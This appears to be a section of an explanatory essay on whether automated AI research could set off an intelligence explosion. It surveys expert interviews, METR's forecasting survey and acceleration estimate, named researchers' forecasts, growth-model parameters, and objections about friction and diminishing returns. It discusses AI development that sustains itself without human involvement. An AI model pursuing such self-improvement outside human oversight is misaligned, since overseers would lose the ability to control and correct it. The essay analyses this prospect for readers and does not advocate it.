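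Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, and 20 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can produce any number of ideas.

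Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvements, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. The company researchers said they had seen progress first-hand and earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one participant said that raising such scenarios at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

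Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion for participants as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself and no longer needs people. This makes the answers harder to interpret, because a participant who expected self-sustaining growth with people still involved, or full automation followed by a slowdown, would have agreed with only half of the definition.

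The sample was also far from random. The researchers found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who take the idea seriously were probably more likely to accept the invitation, so we can't infer that 92% of AI researchers consider RSI possible. The interviews are more useful as a record of the participants' reasons.

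### METR's pilot survey

In August 2025 METR (2025) published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both quadruples it.

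The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. These are not probabilities of a self-sustaining loop, because a large one-time gain from automation or much faster chip purchases could also triple the pace for two years. Both groups thought such fast chip purchases were unlikely.

Participants also forecast what would happen if AI reached certain milestones, which bears more directly on whether full automation is sufficient. Assuming that AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. With so few participants, one or two people can shift a median, and METR calls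 the results only suggestive.

At least one company's progress has since accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models were gaining capability 1.9 times as fast as before, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The last two-year period that could satisfy the survey question covers 2027 and 2028. To average three times the old rate over that period, a pace that started at 1.9 times and rose steadily would have to reach about 4.1 times by the end. This is only a rough guide, because the survey compares progress with 2018 to 2024 and the newer estimate uses a later baseline.

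Even a twofold speed-up surprised many informed people. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### Forecasts of two different events

In May 2026 Clark gave at least a 60% chance that AI research would happen without any human involvement by the end of 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced much shorter timelines in November (Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Two weeks later he hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

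| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI that could plausibly build its own successor, by the end of 2028 | 60% or more | Full automation |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months | Full automation |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | Result of acceleration |
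| Kokotajlo | Fully automated AI research in 2027 | Slightly above 50% | Full automation |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | Above 50% | Acceleration |
| Erdil | The same explosion, before 2029 | About 20% | Acceleration |

Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% are therefore compatible. If you accept Clark's figure and Forethought's rough estimate of a 50% chance that software progress would accelerate once AI had automated the research, there is a 30% chance that full automation arrives by the end of 2028 and sets off acceleration, though the acceleration might come later. The possibility of a loop that sustained itself while people still did some of the work would add to that figure, but the table has no separate probability for it.

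The forecasts are not independent of each other either. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how many people revised their timelines in response to METR's report on Anthropic, so several of the new forecasts rest partly on the same redacted evidence. Some forecasters also have a stake in the outcome. Clark works at Anthropic, and ETV Bharat reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public during METR's study. A company gains when investors believe its technology is about to improve enormously. But Erdil works for one of Anthropic's main rivals and is the most sceptical of the four, so an employer's interests don't determine a forecast.

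### The reasons behind the numbers

Clark argues that AI research is mostly engineering, and that AI can already do most of that engineering. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results from a paper's code, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On a harder test, agents trained small models to do better on various benchmarks. The models they trained scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by expert teams. In Clark's view, progress usually comes from scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely depends on a brilliant idea like the transformer.

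Clark did not think AI could yet invent radically new ideas, but expected that even uncreative systems could improve themselves, though more slowly. The forecast could therefore come true without an intelligence explosion. Clark doubted AI's creativity partly because the best examples of it were few and modest. In one project, mathematicians used AI on about 700 open problems and judged only one of the 13 resulting solutions interesting.

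That doubt soon weakened considerably. In the autumn, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 88 hours. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030, and rapid progress in mathematics is a main reason. Patel argues that AI succeeds in mathematics by being very persistent and combining ideas from different fields, and that this approach is even more useful in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants a training method that works. Patel gives the transformer as an example, citing an AI researcher's argument that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

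Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. His reply is strong for well-defined problems, but checking a proof by computer costs far less than testing a new pretraining method at full scale. Agents might have assembled the transformer two years earlier, but small tests would have revealed only part of its advantage.

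Patel's forecast also needs a second step, from AI that matches the best AI researchers to AI that matches the best experts in every field. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Chan and colleagues, including Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, offer a calculation that makes such a jump look possible. They average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. If efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, the pace of doubling rises tenfold in about a year and a half.

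The result depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.6 and the same r, a tenfold acceleration would take about three years. Both calculations assume that AI has already automated all the research and that chips and data don't run short.

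According to Erdil, the main disagreement with Kokotajlo is over whether AI systems with a fixed supply of chips and data could improve by many orders of magnitude before stalling. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to put the chance of this happening in the next three years above 10–20%. Kokotajlo expects full automation of AI research soon and thinks it will more likely than not lead to a large acceleration. Kokotajlo thinks AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear fairly quickly.

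Other sceptics stress rising costs. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out. In Jones's model, ideas getting harder to find means only that β is positive, and growth can still accelerate if λ is larger than β.

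### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert argues in an Interconnects essay that an intelligence explosion requires a closed loop in which each model brings bigger improvements than the last, without friction increasing. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects friction to make progress look more linear than exponential.

One source of friction is that agents optimise narrow targets, while the best researchers have to balance many goals. Agents can reduce a model's errors at predicting text, but that does not always make the model more useful. Lambert recalls that AutoML, software that searches for better network designs and settings, caused excitement between 2017 and 2022 but never changed Lambert's own work.

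Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers a similar objection by proposing broader tests. Developers could measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on material from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that good learning methods tend to work outside the task that inspired them, as the transformer did after its invention for translation. Broader tests would make it harder to improve a score without improving the model, but they would make each experiment more expensive. Testing a new pretraining method on pre-1700 material, for instance, would require training a whole model on that material.

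Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running many agents in parallel, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Human direction is another limit. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, so by Amdahl's law the time people spend directing agents limits the overall speedup. Clark points out that agents can already manage other agents. That could reduce how much directing people have to do, but it would not make the agents' ideas more varied.

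The last source of friction is company politics. Research leaders decide which projects get chips worth billions of dollars, and Lambert thinks they are unlikely to let AI systems run experiments on that scale entirely by themselves.

Friction alone does not prevent acceleration, because in Burtsev's formula a loop can lose some of its gains and still be above the threshold. Lambert's conclusion requires the losses to grow as companies add agents. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it across a whole company. The doubling of Anthropic's pace looks like evidence against linear progress, but Lambert also predicted at least a year of rapid gains as companies learned to use the new tools, so we need a longer record to decide between the two views.

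### Ball's two scenarios

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, written for Hyperdimensional in early 2026, Dean Ball assumes that companies will automate much of their research and asks how much this will change. Ball describes one outcome in which AI improves faster but remains the same kind of technology, and another in which automated research changes the field fundamentally.

Ball imagines a company with 800 people looking for efficiency gains within the present paradigm and 200 investigating new paradigms. Ball uses an estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that today's researchers improve efficiency about fourfold a year. The table converts Ball's scenarios for adding automated researchers into doublings.

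| Effect on the yearly efficiency gain | Gain per year | Doublings per year | Pace compared with today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new gains to find | 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% larger | 4.8-fold | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Twice as large | 8-fold | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Ten times as large | 40-fold | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Ball thought the last scenario was unlikely because human researchers may already have been finding most of the practical improvements. But if Anthropic's training compute kept growing at its usual rate, METR's estimates imply roughly three to five doublings a year, which is about the range of the last two rows. Progress within the present paradigm may therefore have sped up more than Ball expected.

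Whether AI can find new paradigms is a separate question. Ball notes that models rarely produce great research ideas, but questions whether they need to, since a brilliant person could use many automated junior researchers to test ideas that would otherwise be impractical to test. Patel's account of the transformer suggests that AI might find a new design by combining known ideas. Lambert instead expects AI to become extremely good at refining existing methods, but not to make the discoveries needed for new abilities such as continual learning.
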